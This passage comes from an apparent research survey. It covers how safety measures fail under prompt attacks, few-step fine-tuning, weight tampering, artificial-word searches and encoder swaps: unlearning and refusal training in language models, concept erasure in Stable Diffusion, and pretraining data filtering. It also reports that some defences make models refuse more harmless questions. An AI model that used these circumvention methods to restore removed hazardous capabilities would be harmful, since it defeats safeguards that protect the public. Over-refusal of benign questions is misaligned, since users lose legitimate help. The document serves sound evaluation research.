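Scrambling can work well against users who can only send prompts. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained two open models on 100 harmful requests, along with 1,000 harmless dialogues to preserve general ability. They then tested the models on 100 other harmful requests, disguised in several ways. With ten handwritten disguises, Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer 67.8 per cent of the time before it was trained on the harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals lowered this to 54.3 per cent, while two scrambling methods, circuit breaking and RMU, lowered it to 3.9 and 0.5 per cent. The starting figure would probably be lower for the model Meta released, because the researchers had already fine-tuned theirs on the harmless dialogues, which can weaken refusals.

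The protection was weaker against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. On the other model, Mistral 7B, this attack succeeded 52 per cent of the time after RMU, down from 73 per cent. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests, such as writing hateful posts, which don't depend on specific knowledge. The safer models also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous. For Llama 3.1, the share refused rose from 4 per cent to 5.2 with circuit breaking, 11.6 with RMU and 29.6 with a method based on NPO.

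Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the protection on unseen requests a ripple effect. For example, a model that unlearns theft may also lose the ability to explain bomb-making. They trace this to the model's activations, where harmful replies cluster apart from harmless ones. The effect helps defence, but it also suggests that the training isn't deleting facts. A hundred examples about other crimes don't reveal where the model stores the steps for making a bomb, but they can train the model to derail any reply that falls in the harmful cluster. If one shared mechanism hides all the harmful knowledge, disabling it could make all of that knowledge accessible again.

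Prompts can sometimes get around unlearning. Zhang, Qian and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly before unlearning and wrongly afterwards, and emphasised the keywords that the original model had relied on. Averaged over six unlearning methods, this recovered 51 per cent of the forgotten answers about news, 31 per cent about the Harry Potter books and 54 per cent about hazardous biology. The researchers had some advantages over an ordinary user, because they used the original model to find the keywords and tried several combinations of them for each question. The biology questions had only a few possible answers, so some of those recovered through repeated attempts may be lucky guesses.

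Unlearning for longer made the answers harder to recover, but it also made the models produce more nonsense. As training continued, NPO went from leaving answers recoverable to producing nonsense. RMU did less damage, but the recovery rate for answers hardly fell. None of the six methods came close to avoiding both problems.

### Recovery or fresh teaching?

If an unlearned model answers correctly again after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have taught it the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules out this explanation. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The developer has the model unlearn all of them. The tester then fine-tunes the model on some of the facts (T) and asks about the rest (V). Since T contains nothing about V,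 the model can answer questions about V only if the information was still in its weights.

The test approximates an exact definition. Let θ be the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the answer to a question, treated as something that could have turned out differently. The information is gone when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The standard of statistical independence can be applied to a model's weights instead of a representation. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removed this fact completely, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way from those of a model whose training data reflected a world where the organization was founded in 1949, after the same unlearning.

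Deeb and Roger worked mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They used three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions from unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping questions removed. They divided each set into five groups of 157, fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5 per cent. Unlearning used plain text, while fine-tuning and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by making the model forget the facts in only one format.

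They reported the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70 per cent, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 61.6 per cent after fine-tuning, which is still 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing. Even when Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25 per cent, fine-tuning brought back most of the forgotten dates.

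The results were quite different for facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model invented names and birth years, then applied the unlearning methods. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. That is about the same as a model that had never learned the facts, which scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same fine-tuning. So training can remove knowledge from the weights, at least when earlier fine-tuning put it there. Deeb and Roger suspect that such knowledge is more superficial, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

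The popular benchmark TOFU teaches a model fictional facts and then measures how well it unlearns them. A method can do well on TOFU and still fail to remove what a model learned in pretraining.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that information is gone. A method that hid every fact separately, in its own part of the network, might pass the test because exposing T would not expose V. To see how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid the birthdays of some people but not of others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35 per cent, and fine-tuning on some of them raised its accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. A more important limit for safety is that the test works for separate facts but not for skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the others.

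### How little it takes to undo the training

Deeb and Roger's tester needs several hundred of the forgotten facts. Łucki and colleagues showed that far less text is enough, and that it doesn't have to be about the forgotten subject. They compared the unlearning methods RMU and NPO with DPO refusal training on Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights. The original Zephyr answered 64.4 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

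| Biology questions answered correctly | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the safety training | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Best answer read from any single layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| With an optimised prefix before each question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| With the main directions of change removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| After fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain domain | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

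The second row gives the accuracy when the researchers translated each layer's activations directly into an answer. By this measure RMU looks much better than refusal training, because almost nothing about the right answer can be read from any layer. But after fine-tuning on ten texts, RMU does worst, so testing the activations alone would have given a false impression of safety. This test fails because RMU scrambles the activations but leaves in place the weights that would normally produce the answer. NPO kept the most knowledge hidden, but it lowered general knowledge from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent on a standard exam, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

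These results are good evidence for the second premise of the argument against downstream safety, that layers added on top leave the concept in place. They also support the premise that recovering the concept takes little effort, although a multiple-choice test measures knowledge about weapons rather than the ability to give working instructions.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's activations or weights. The table shows five of the eight removal methods, with chat quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

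| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Chat quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous biology by 44 points. The best prompt attack recovered two of those points, and the best tampering attack recovered 40. The method therefore gives real protection against someone who can only send prompts, but very little against someone with the weights, because none of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of the fine-tuning used papers from the forget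 domain and could have taught the models something new, but the best tampering attack on the original model raised its accuracy by only one point.

Only TAR, short for tamper attack resistance, withstood tampering, and it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. Che and colleagues combine both sides in one score:

S = (drop in hazardous accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original hazardous accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

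A perfect method scores 1, and the original model scores 0. General ability is measured as a weighted average of two exam scores and chat quality. Circuit breaking lowered it by 0.01, so it scores (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered it by 0.38, so it scores (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or 0.09.

Tampering tests are also useful to companies that never release their weights, because no tester can try every prompt. In 64 of the 65 models that Che and colleagues examined, fine-tuning brought back at least as much as the best prompt attack. In 60 of the 65, it brought back at least as much as a private attack from Britain's AI Security Institute. A company can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might bring out, although all 65 were versions of one model.

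### Losing safeguards by accident

People also damage safeguards unintentionally. Jain's group warned in 2023 that if refusal is a thin layer on top of a skill, training on something unrelated may wear the refusal away.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects safety in 21 open models with up to eight billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on harmless data and, separately, on harmful data, then scored its answers to harmful requests from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. For each kind of attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the one that damaged safety most without lowering the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models stopped refusing but could no longer give competent answers, and one of these fell from 59 to 18 per cent on the exam.

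Harmless fine-tuning gave the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3 an average score of 0.35. That was the worst result across many settings, so a customer adapting a model would usually do less harm. Deliberate attacks averaged 0.85. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that other researchers had modified to make tampering harder. Larger models were no safer. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples.

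Accidental damage matters most for hosted fine-tuning. Unlike a developer who has published the weights, the hosting company can check a customer's data for harmful examples. But data without any can still weaken refusals, so the company also has to test the finished model. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, which is closer to what might get past a company's checks. Against this attack, a defence called Booster cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model, from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of a version of Llama 3 only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, where the attacker chose the data and settings freely, the defended models all scored at least 0.82.

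### Defences designed to survive retraining

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out what a successful defence would have to do. It must resist harmful training, preserve the model's general ability and work against harmful data that the defender hasn't seen. Ideally it should also allow harmless fine-tuning, since otherwise people with innocent purposes would have a reason to break it. Let f(M_t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of an attacker's training, and φ the highest acceptable level. The defence is strong if

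f(M_t) ≤ φ

for every t, and weak if this holds only up to some number of steps. A weak defence can be enough when that number exceeds the attacker's budget. In Creţu and colleagues' terms, it makes t₁ large.

TAR tries to make a model resistant to fine-tuning attacks by simulating them during training and adjusting the weights until they stop working. Hossain and colleagues tested the version for refusals. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model's exam accuracy was only 18 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended model. RepNoise adds noise to harmful representations throughout the network to stop fine-tuning from using them. Deeb and Roger tested it with a wide range of learning rates and recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

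Newer methods try to make the forgetting itself more stable. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO leaves the weights at a sharp minimum, a point where the loss is low but rises steeply in every direction. A small push from fine-tuning is then enough to undo the unlearning. The proposed remedy is to minimise

max L_forget(θ + δ) + λ L_retain(θ)

over the weights θ, where L_forget is low when the model has forgotten, λ sets the weight of the retain texts, and the maximum is over all small changes δ to the weights. The training then looks for a region in which the model stays ignorant even when someone disturbs the weights a little. The survey reports that this makes NPO about as robust as TAR with much less computing. It protects against small changes, though, and an attacker can keep training until the change is large.

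Other methods try to change representations more selectively. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for pushing activations in a random direction regardless of which features contain the unwanted knowledge, and targets particular features instead. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) combines preference training with erasing toxic representations. Its evaluation includes the main attacks from Łucki and colleagues, such as fine-tuning on ten forget examples, which suggests that developers have begun to accept recovery tests as part of evaluation.

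Those tests remain hard to pass. *BLADE* (2026) held up well against four kinds of attack that don't change the weights, including rephrased questions and optimised prompts, but did worse when the attacker could fine-tune on the forgotten data. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also found that relearning did much more damage than prompts. Both papers report these tests on TOFU, whose facts the model learned in fine-tuning, so the methods may do worse on knowledge from pretraining.

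The results for these 2026 methods also come from their developers, and defences in this field have often failed when outsiders tested them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defence tested by other researchers lasted several hundred. Hossain's group tested seven published defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Those defences were designed to protect refusals, so the result may not apply to the newest unlearning methods. But no method in the outside tests by Che, Deeb, Hossain and their colleagues has both resisted determined fine-tuning and kept the model useful.

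A defence that lasted several hundred steps rather than 16 would stop some attackers. How much it achieves depends on how many steps a model that never learned the subject would need to learn it. Jain's group had such a model as a control for plot twists, but most tests of unlearning have none. Researchers who filter pretraining data have compared such models with RMU and circuit breaking. A more drastic option is to train a new network to imitate the unlearned one, in the hope that it will copy the behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

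## Erasing concepts from image generators with a frozen text encoder

Stable Diffusion's text encoder and U-Net are separate networks, so a developer can retrain either one without changing the other. Both encode some information about concepts such as nudity, and erasing a concept from one network doesn't remove it from the other.

### How a prompt steers the picture

Each of the U-Net's cross-attention layers multiplies every token's vector by two learned matrices, W_K and W_V, to get a key and a value. The better a region of the image matches a token's key, the more of that token's value it takes in. As *TRACE* (2025) explains, these matrices determine how concepts in the prompt influence the image, which makes them an obvious target for erasure.

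The generator then exaggerates the prompt's influence. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise twice, with the prompt c and without it, and the generator combines the two predictions:

ε̃ = ε(z_t, t) + α(ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, t))

A common value for the strength α is 7.5. Suppose the U-Net's prediction for one number in the compressed image is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. The generator then uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, so a small difference between the two predictions has a large effect on the picture.

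### Where erasure can act

Some methods work only at run time. Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts use guidance to steer the image away from an unwanted concept as it forms. SAFREE edits the prompt's vectors before the U-Net receives them, as a LEACE layer would. These methods are fairly weak against hostile prompts. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested three sets of prompts designed to produce nudity. The prompts worked 93 per cent of the time on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 82 per cent with a strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion and 56 per cent with SAFREE.

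Other methods change the U-Net and leave the text encoder frozen. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the U-Net to make a new prediction when the prompt names the concept:

ε_new(z_t, c, t) = ε(z_t, t) − η(ε(z_t, c, t) − ε(z_t, t))

With η = 1 and the numbers above, the new prediction is 0.1 instead of 0.3. If the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, guidance now gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, so naming the concept pushes the image away from it. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, and the ESD-u version changes the other layers.

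Concept ablation trains the U-Net to treat the concept's name like a more general term. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does something similar without training. It calculates a new W_K and W_V so that, for example, a celebrity's name gets the keys and values of "a celebrity", while the keys and values of other concepts change as little as possible. The calculation takes about two seconds, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports erasing up to 100 concepts with little effect on ordinary images.

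A developer can also retrain the text encoder and leave the U-Net frozen.

| Where the method acts | What stays unchanged | How someone with the weights can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt vectors or denoising steps, at run time | All the weights | Run the generator without the extra step |
| U-Net | Text encoder | Put back the original U-Net, if it is available |
| Text encoder | U-Net | Put back the original encoder, which is often public |

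Stable Diffusion's original weights are all public, so anyone can undo any of these changes by downloading the originals. Even if a developer keeps the original U-Net private, an edited text encoder is easy to replace when the original encoder came from somewhere else, as Stable Diffusion's did. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to safety-tuned encoders.

### Searching for the erased concept

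ESD's developers presented it as hard to get around because it changes the model's weights. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim for ESD and six other methods. In its tests, the attacker has the weights and a few pictures of the erased concept but doesn't alter the model. The attacker searches for an artificial word, a vector that matches no word in the dictionary, that would make the model draw the concept.

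They tried this with ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes. An image classifier recognised the right object in 77.9 per cent of the original model's pictures. After ESD, it recognised the object in 0.2 per cent of pictures when the prompt named it, and in 60.1 per cent when the prompt used the artificial word. The figures for UCE were 2.9 and 59.4 per cent, and for concept ablation 0.04 and 45.5 per cent. With the two run-time methods, the artificial word worked about as well as a plain prompt on the original model.

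An artificial word is a list of numbers fitted to pictures, so fitting it might add the concept to the model instead of finding it there. Pham and colleagues tested this by training two small generators on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of them. The search worked significantly worse for the missing digit. It also worked worse on Stable Diffusion for concepts that were probably absent from its training data. Most of what the search recovered was therefore probably in the weights already, though results from small digit generators may not hold for generators trained on the web.

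Results varied a lot between concepts, so an average can hide how much more deeply a method erases some than others. After erasure with Forget-Me-Not, the search found no way to produce churches or springer spaniels, but it recovered parachutes 93 per cent of the time.

ESD fails in this test because it trains on the concept's name. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), the researchers searched for artificial words at different distances from "Van Gogh". ESD blocked those close to the name but let through many of those further away. They proposed an erasure method that doesn't depend on a prompt. They fine-tune a copy of the model to produce the concept, then subtract the resulting change from the original weights:

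θ_new = θ − α(θ_tuned − θ)

The difference in brackets is called a task vector, and α here sets the strength of the edit. The researchers tested a digit generator whose prompts were only eight numbers long, so they could search a grid of possible prompts exhaustively. Subtracting the task vector made the erased digit harder to reach than training on its name did.

### Steering away or destroying

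*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. A method may steer the image away from the concept while leaving the U-Net's knowledge of it intact, or it may make pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. The researchers expected that, when a prompt names the erased concept, a model that is only steered away would draw varied substitutes, whereas a model that has lost the concept would keep drawing the nearest thing it still can. ESD produced varied substitutes, while task vectors and gradient ascent often produced the same one repeatedly.

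Lu and colleagues then tried several ways to bring back ten objects and three artistic styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. For the original model, this was about 78 per cent of the time. For "extra noise", they added noise after every denoising step and kept the best of several pictures. For "started image", the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the erased model did the rest.

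| Method | Concept's name | Artificial word | Extra noise | Started image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
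| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful when tested only with the concept's name. Their results differ sharply with the artificial word, and the three methods that resist it also do the most damage to unrelated concepts. UCE does the least damage but is the worst at hiding the concept.

A method can also pass one test and fail another. A model edited with STEREO resisted artificial words, but when given images that the original model had started, it finished a fifth of them as pictures of the erased concept. The original model accounts for some of these, because it had already laid out the picture. A model edited with the task vector also resisted the artificial word, but when the researchers masked part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, it filled the gap recognisably.

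"Destroying" is a strong word for what these tests measure, which is how well erasure resists unusual inputs. None of them involves retraining the model, so they don't show how quickly the concept would return under fine-tuning.

### When later training brings a concept back

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models after erasing concepts from them, without trying to recover those concepts. They used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained each model further on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with three kinds of object, and with unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. Each cell in the table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after the further training.

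| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 65% → 67% |

The celebrity results are the most informative because, as in Deeb and Roger's test of language models, the extra training data don't contain what was erased. A face that returns must therefore have remained in the weights. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, their faces began to return within 20 steps of training on 250 images.

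UCE was the most stable method here, but also the easiest to get around with an artificial word. It redirects a person's name without changing the U-Net's representation of the person. A customer who fine-tunes a UCE-edited model on other people is therefore unlikely to reconnect the name and bring a celebrity back by accident. Someone trying to recover that celebrity can do so easily, however, because an artificial word doesn't need the name. UCE also needs a concept with a name, and it left unsafe content in 65 per cent of the test images even before the extra training.

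Suriyakumar and colleagues also describe what they call incidental resurgence. After erasing automobiles from one model and fine-tuning it on other objects, they asked it for an airplane and got an automobile. If the erased concept were harmful, the model could show it to users who didn't want to see it.

They offer a theoretical explanation based on a linear model, but the experiments are better evidence. Suppose the erased concept occupies a set of directions C in the model, and the new training data push the weights along a set of directions S. If every direction in S overlaps with C, the new training must also change the weights along C. They conclude that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable, but the bound they prove is weaker than that. It depends on the direction in S that overlaps least with C, so it drops to zero if even one direction does not overlap with C. It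 also shows only that the weights will move along C, which need not return them to where they were.

### Retraining the text encoder

If the frozen encoder tells the U-Net that a prompt involves nudity, a developer can unfreeze the encoder and train it not to. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, write the aim that several methods share as

E(x) ≈ E₀(clean(x))

Here E₀ is the original encoder, E is the encoder being trained, and clean(x) is the input x with the harmful content removed. E should map "a topless woman in a garden" to roughly the vector that E₀ gives "a woman in a garden". For a harmless input, clean(x) is x, so its vector should stay the same.

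Safe-CLIP, published in 2024 by some of the same researchers, trained on sets of four items: a safe caption, a safe image, and an unsafe version of each. It moved the vector of each unsafe item towards the vector of its safe version. This made the encoder much worse at ordinary tasks. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), it lost about 22 per cent of its accuracy at sorting images into categories without specific training.

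SafeR-CLIP attributes part of the loss in accuracy to poorly matched caption pairs. In one dataset, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child was paired with a safe caption about a cake next to fruit. SafeR-CLIP instead uses the closest safe caption, such as one about a child at a table with some food, and recovers up to 8 per cent in accuracy. The paper also mentions unsafe weight manipulation, which needs less computation and suppresses the weights associated with unsafe content at run time, but reports that it improves safety only a little and doesn't transfer well to other tasks.

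ShieldCLIP corrects a different fault in the training data. Earlier methods treated both the caption and the image in every generated "unsafe" pair as unsafe. Poppi and colleagues labelled the two separately and found that 48 per cent of their generated pairs contained at least one safe item, which the older approach would have moved unnecessarily. ShieldCLIP moves only the unsafe items. On a standard set of prompts that tend to produce harmful pictures, it lowered the share of harmful images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 38.1 to 3.5 per cent. The share was 21.8 per cent with Safe-CLIP, 16.8 with SafeR-CLIP, 24.3 with UCE and 37.0 with ESD. A safety classifier not used to label the training data also ranked ShieldCLIP best.

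Retraining an encoder can protect more than one model that uses it. When researchers put ShieldCLIP's image encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, the share of harmful descriptions for one set of nude images fell from 58.6 to 12.5 per cent.

### Making prompts indistinguishable

TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) trains a small classifier to tell the vectors of unsafe prompts from those of matched safe prompts, and trains the encoder to make the two sets hard for the classifier to distinguish. It doesn't give each unsafe prompt a fixed target. Another loss term keeps the safe prompts' vectors close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds on one chip with 250 pairs of prompts.

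Farashah and colleagues prove a bound that links this training to the pictures. Let R_c be the chance that an unsafe prompt produces the concept, and R_s the chance that a safe prompt does. Then

R_c ≤ R_s + D

where D is the largest difference that any classifier in a suitable class can find between the two groups of vectors. If every such classifier flags nearly the same share of both groups, say 30 and 28 per cent at most, then D is 0.02. With R_s at 1 per cent, at most 3 per cent of unsafe prompts would produce the concept.

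This is guardedness again, now with a consequence for the output, and it still depends on which classifiers are considered. The case for TEA rests on its test results rather than on the bound, for two reasons. The bound requires classifiers that can reproduce the U-Net's response to a whole prompt, but TEA's training uses a two-layer network that sees one token at a time. R_c is also an average over a given set of prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst one.

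Across the three sets of hostile prompts, TEA reduced the average success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 92.6 to 1.1 per cent, while ESD reduced it to 32.6 per cent and UCE to 43.4. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA reduced it from 42.8 to 7.5 per cent. The researchers also erased ten celebrities and ran an attack that used full access to the weights to optimise its prompts. It succeeded in 2 of 50 attempts against TEA, 38 of 50 against UCE and 46 of 50 against ESD.

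### The detail that gets lost

Most of these studies check ordinary image quality with two scores, one comparing the overall statistics of generated and real pictures and the other measuring how well each picture matches its prompt as a whole. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that both scores miss a serious loss in how well pictures match the details of their prompts. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3 on TIFA, a test based on questions about each picture, such as how many vases it contains and what colour they are. The score was 60.1 with the Safe-CLIP encoder and 60.7 with SafeR-CLIP. On another test, the share of prompts for two objects that produced both fell from 34.9 per cent to about 9 per cent with either encoder.

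The loss is easy to overlook when a method looks harmless by other measures. DES, which also retrains the text encoder, slightly improved the overall statistics of the pictures, but its TIFA score was 71.6, and it lost 13 points on prompts about food.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the problem to the arrangement of the vectors. The usual training term keeps each harmless prompt near its old position, but it doesn't preserve the distances between prompts. After safety training the vectors crowd together, and "three golden retrievers" may end up with different neighbours. Under DES, food prompts crowded together most and lost the most detail. Penalising any drop in the spread of the vectors below its original value was enough on its own to raise DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding a term that preserves each prompt's similarity to its neighbours raised the score to 75.4, and hostile prompts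 still succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time on average.

So this kind of safety training doesn't have to remove much detail, at least when it targets only nudity. The comparison did not include TEA or ShieldCLIP, and their published quality scores are the same kind that did not reveal the loss of detail in DES.

### Whether this answers the argument

One premise of the argument against downstream safety is that added layers leave the harmful concept in place. Methods that retrain the encoder do not challenge this premise, because the encoder is no longer frozen. But they are applied after pretraining, so they could still disprove the broader conclusion that safety has to come earlier.

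Erasure methods come fairly close to stopping attackers who can only send prompts. Ready-made attacks succeed about 1 per cent of the time, down from 93 per cent, but a patient attacker who makes many attempts may still get through.

Retrained text encoders fail against people who have the weights, even before any fine-tuning. TEA's proof treats the U-Net as a fixed function of the vectors it receives, so every vector that used to produce nudity still does. The retrained encoder just no longer produces those vectors. Farashah and colleagues put encoders retrained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into Flux without further training, and hostile prompts succeeded much less often. Anyone with the weights can make the opposite swap, replacing a retrained encoder with the original, which still produces the vectors for nudity.

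A developer could make this harder by training a private encoder, erasing the concept from both networks and never releasing the originals. It would still be unclear how much fine-tuning brings the concept back, because studies of the encoder methods provide little evidence on this. Farashah and colleagues did not study attacks that change the weights, and they list resistance to them as future work. ShieldCLIP's main tests cover generated images, retrieved images and captions, but not relearning. The closest evidence comes from edits to the U-Net, where training on unrelated pictures undid several methods.

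As with language models, a fair test would include a control that never learned the concept. Pham and colleagues took a step in this direction with their digit generators, but they tested a search for inputs, not fine-tuning. For a full-sized generator, the control would also need a text encoder pretrained without the concept, because filtering only the U-Net's training images would not change the encoder.

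## Filtering knowledge out of a language model's pretraining data

If a model never learns a subject, its developer doesn't have to remove that knowledge later. Anyone with the weights can still fine-tune the model on the subject, so the case for filtering depends on whether this takes more work than undoing unlearning. Since 2025, several groups have pretrained language models on data that leaves out one subject and then tried to teach the models that subject.

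### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text without documents about the hazardous biology that the WMDP questions cover.

The filter has two stages. The first is a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from 15,231 research papers on the unwanted subjects. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, where a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier scores the text itself. Matching keywords takes almost no computing and leaves only about one document in twelve for the classifier to score. Building and running both stages took 0.83 per cent as much computing as pretraining a model.

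The researchers used the stages in different combinations. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the keyword list catches, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million of 410 million. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain more scientific text. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text when training the filtered models, so every model had the same amount of training.

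The keyword list removes far too much. It includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "memory B cells", and it flagged non-technical articles about the social effects of Covid. On a labelled test set, the list found 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share was probably much lower on the web text. Another version of the filter removed a document only if the classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5. This version removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the list alone.

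### What the filtered models didn't know

A model can score well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options together, and the tester scores each answer separately to check which one the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25 per cent on either version.

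| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter brought the model's score down to the level of guessing. The researchers also trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on ordinary multiple-choice questions, to check whether the filtered models had done badly only because the filter had removed text laid out like exam questions. Both gained about two points on hazardous biology, so the gap between them remained.

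The loss of general knowledge looks small, given how much harmless text the list removed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the non-profit group that trained the models, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. But the tests of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with the subjects to be removed. A virologist would probably notice losses that these tests don't measure.

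*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that keywords cannot separate hazardous science from harmless science because the two share vocabulary and concepts. It proposes keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before each one, so that the model learns what to refuse. This preserves the useful knowledge but also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights, so the model must still be kept from using it, which is the problem filtering was meant to avoid.

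### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well against people who can only send prompts. Circuit breaking was more robust when the prompt included sample questions with answers, and filtering was more robust against an optimised prefix.

Filtering and circuit breaking differed much more under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, on a collection of 24,453 papers that includes the sources of WMDP's biology questions. All the models improved, but the filtered ones finished noticeably below the unfiltered one. An unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to its original level after a little of this training. When they fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

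The Wikipedia result is the clearest sign that circuit breaking had hidden something that filtering had kept out.

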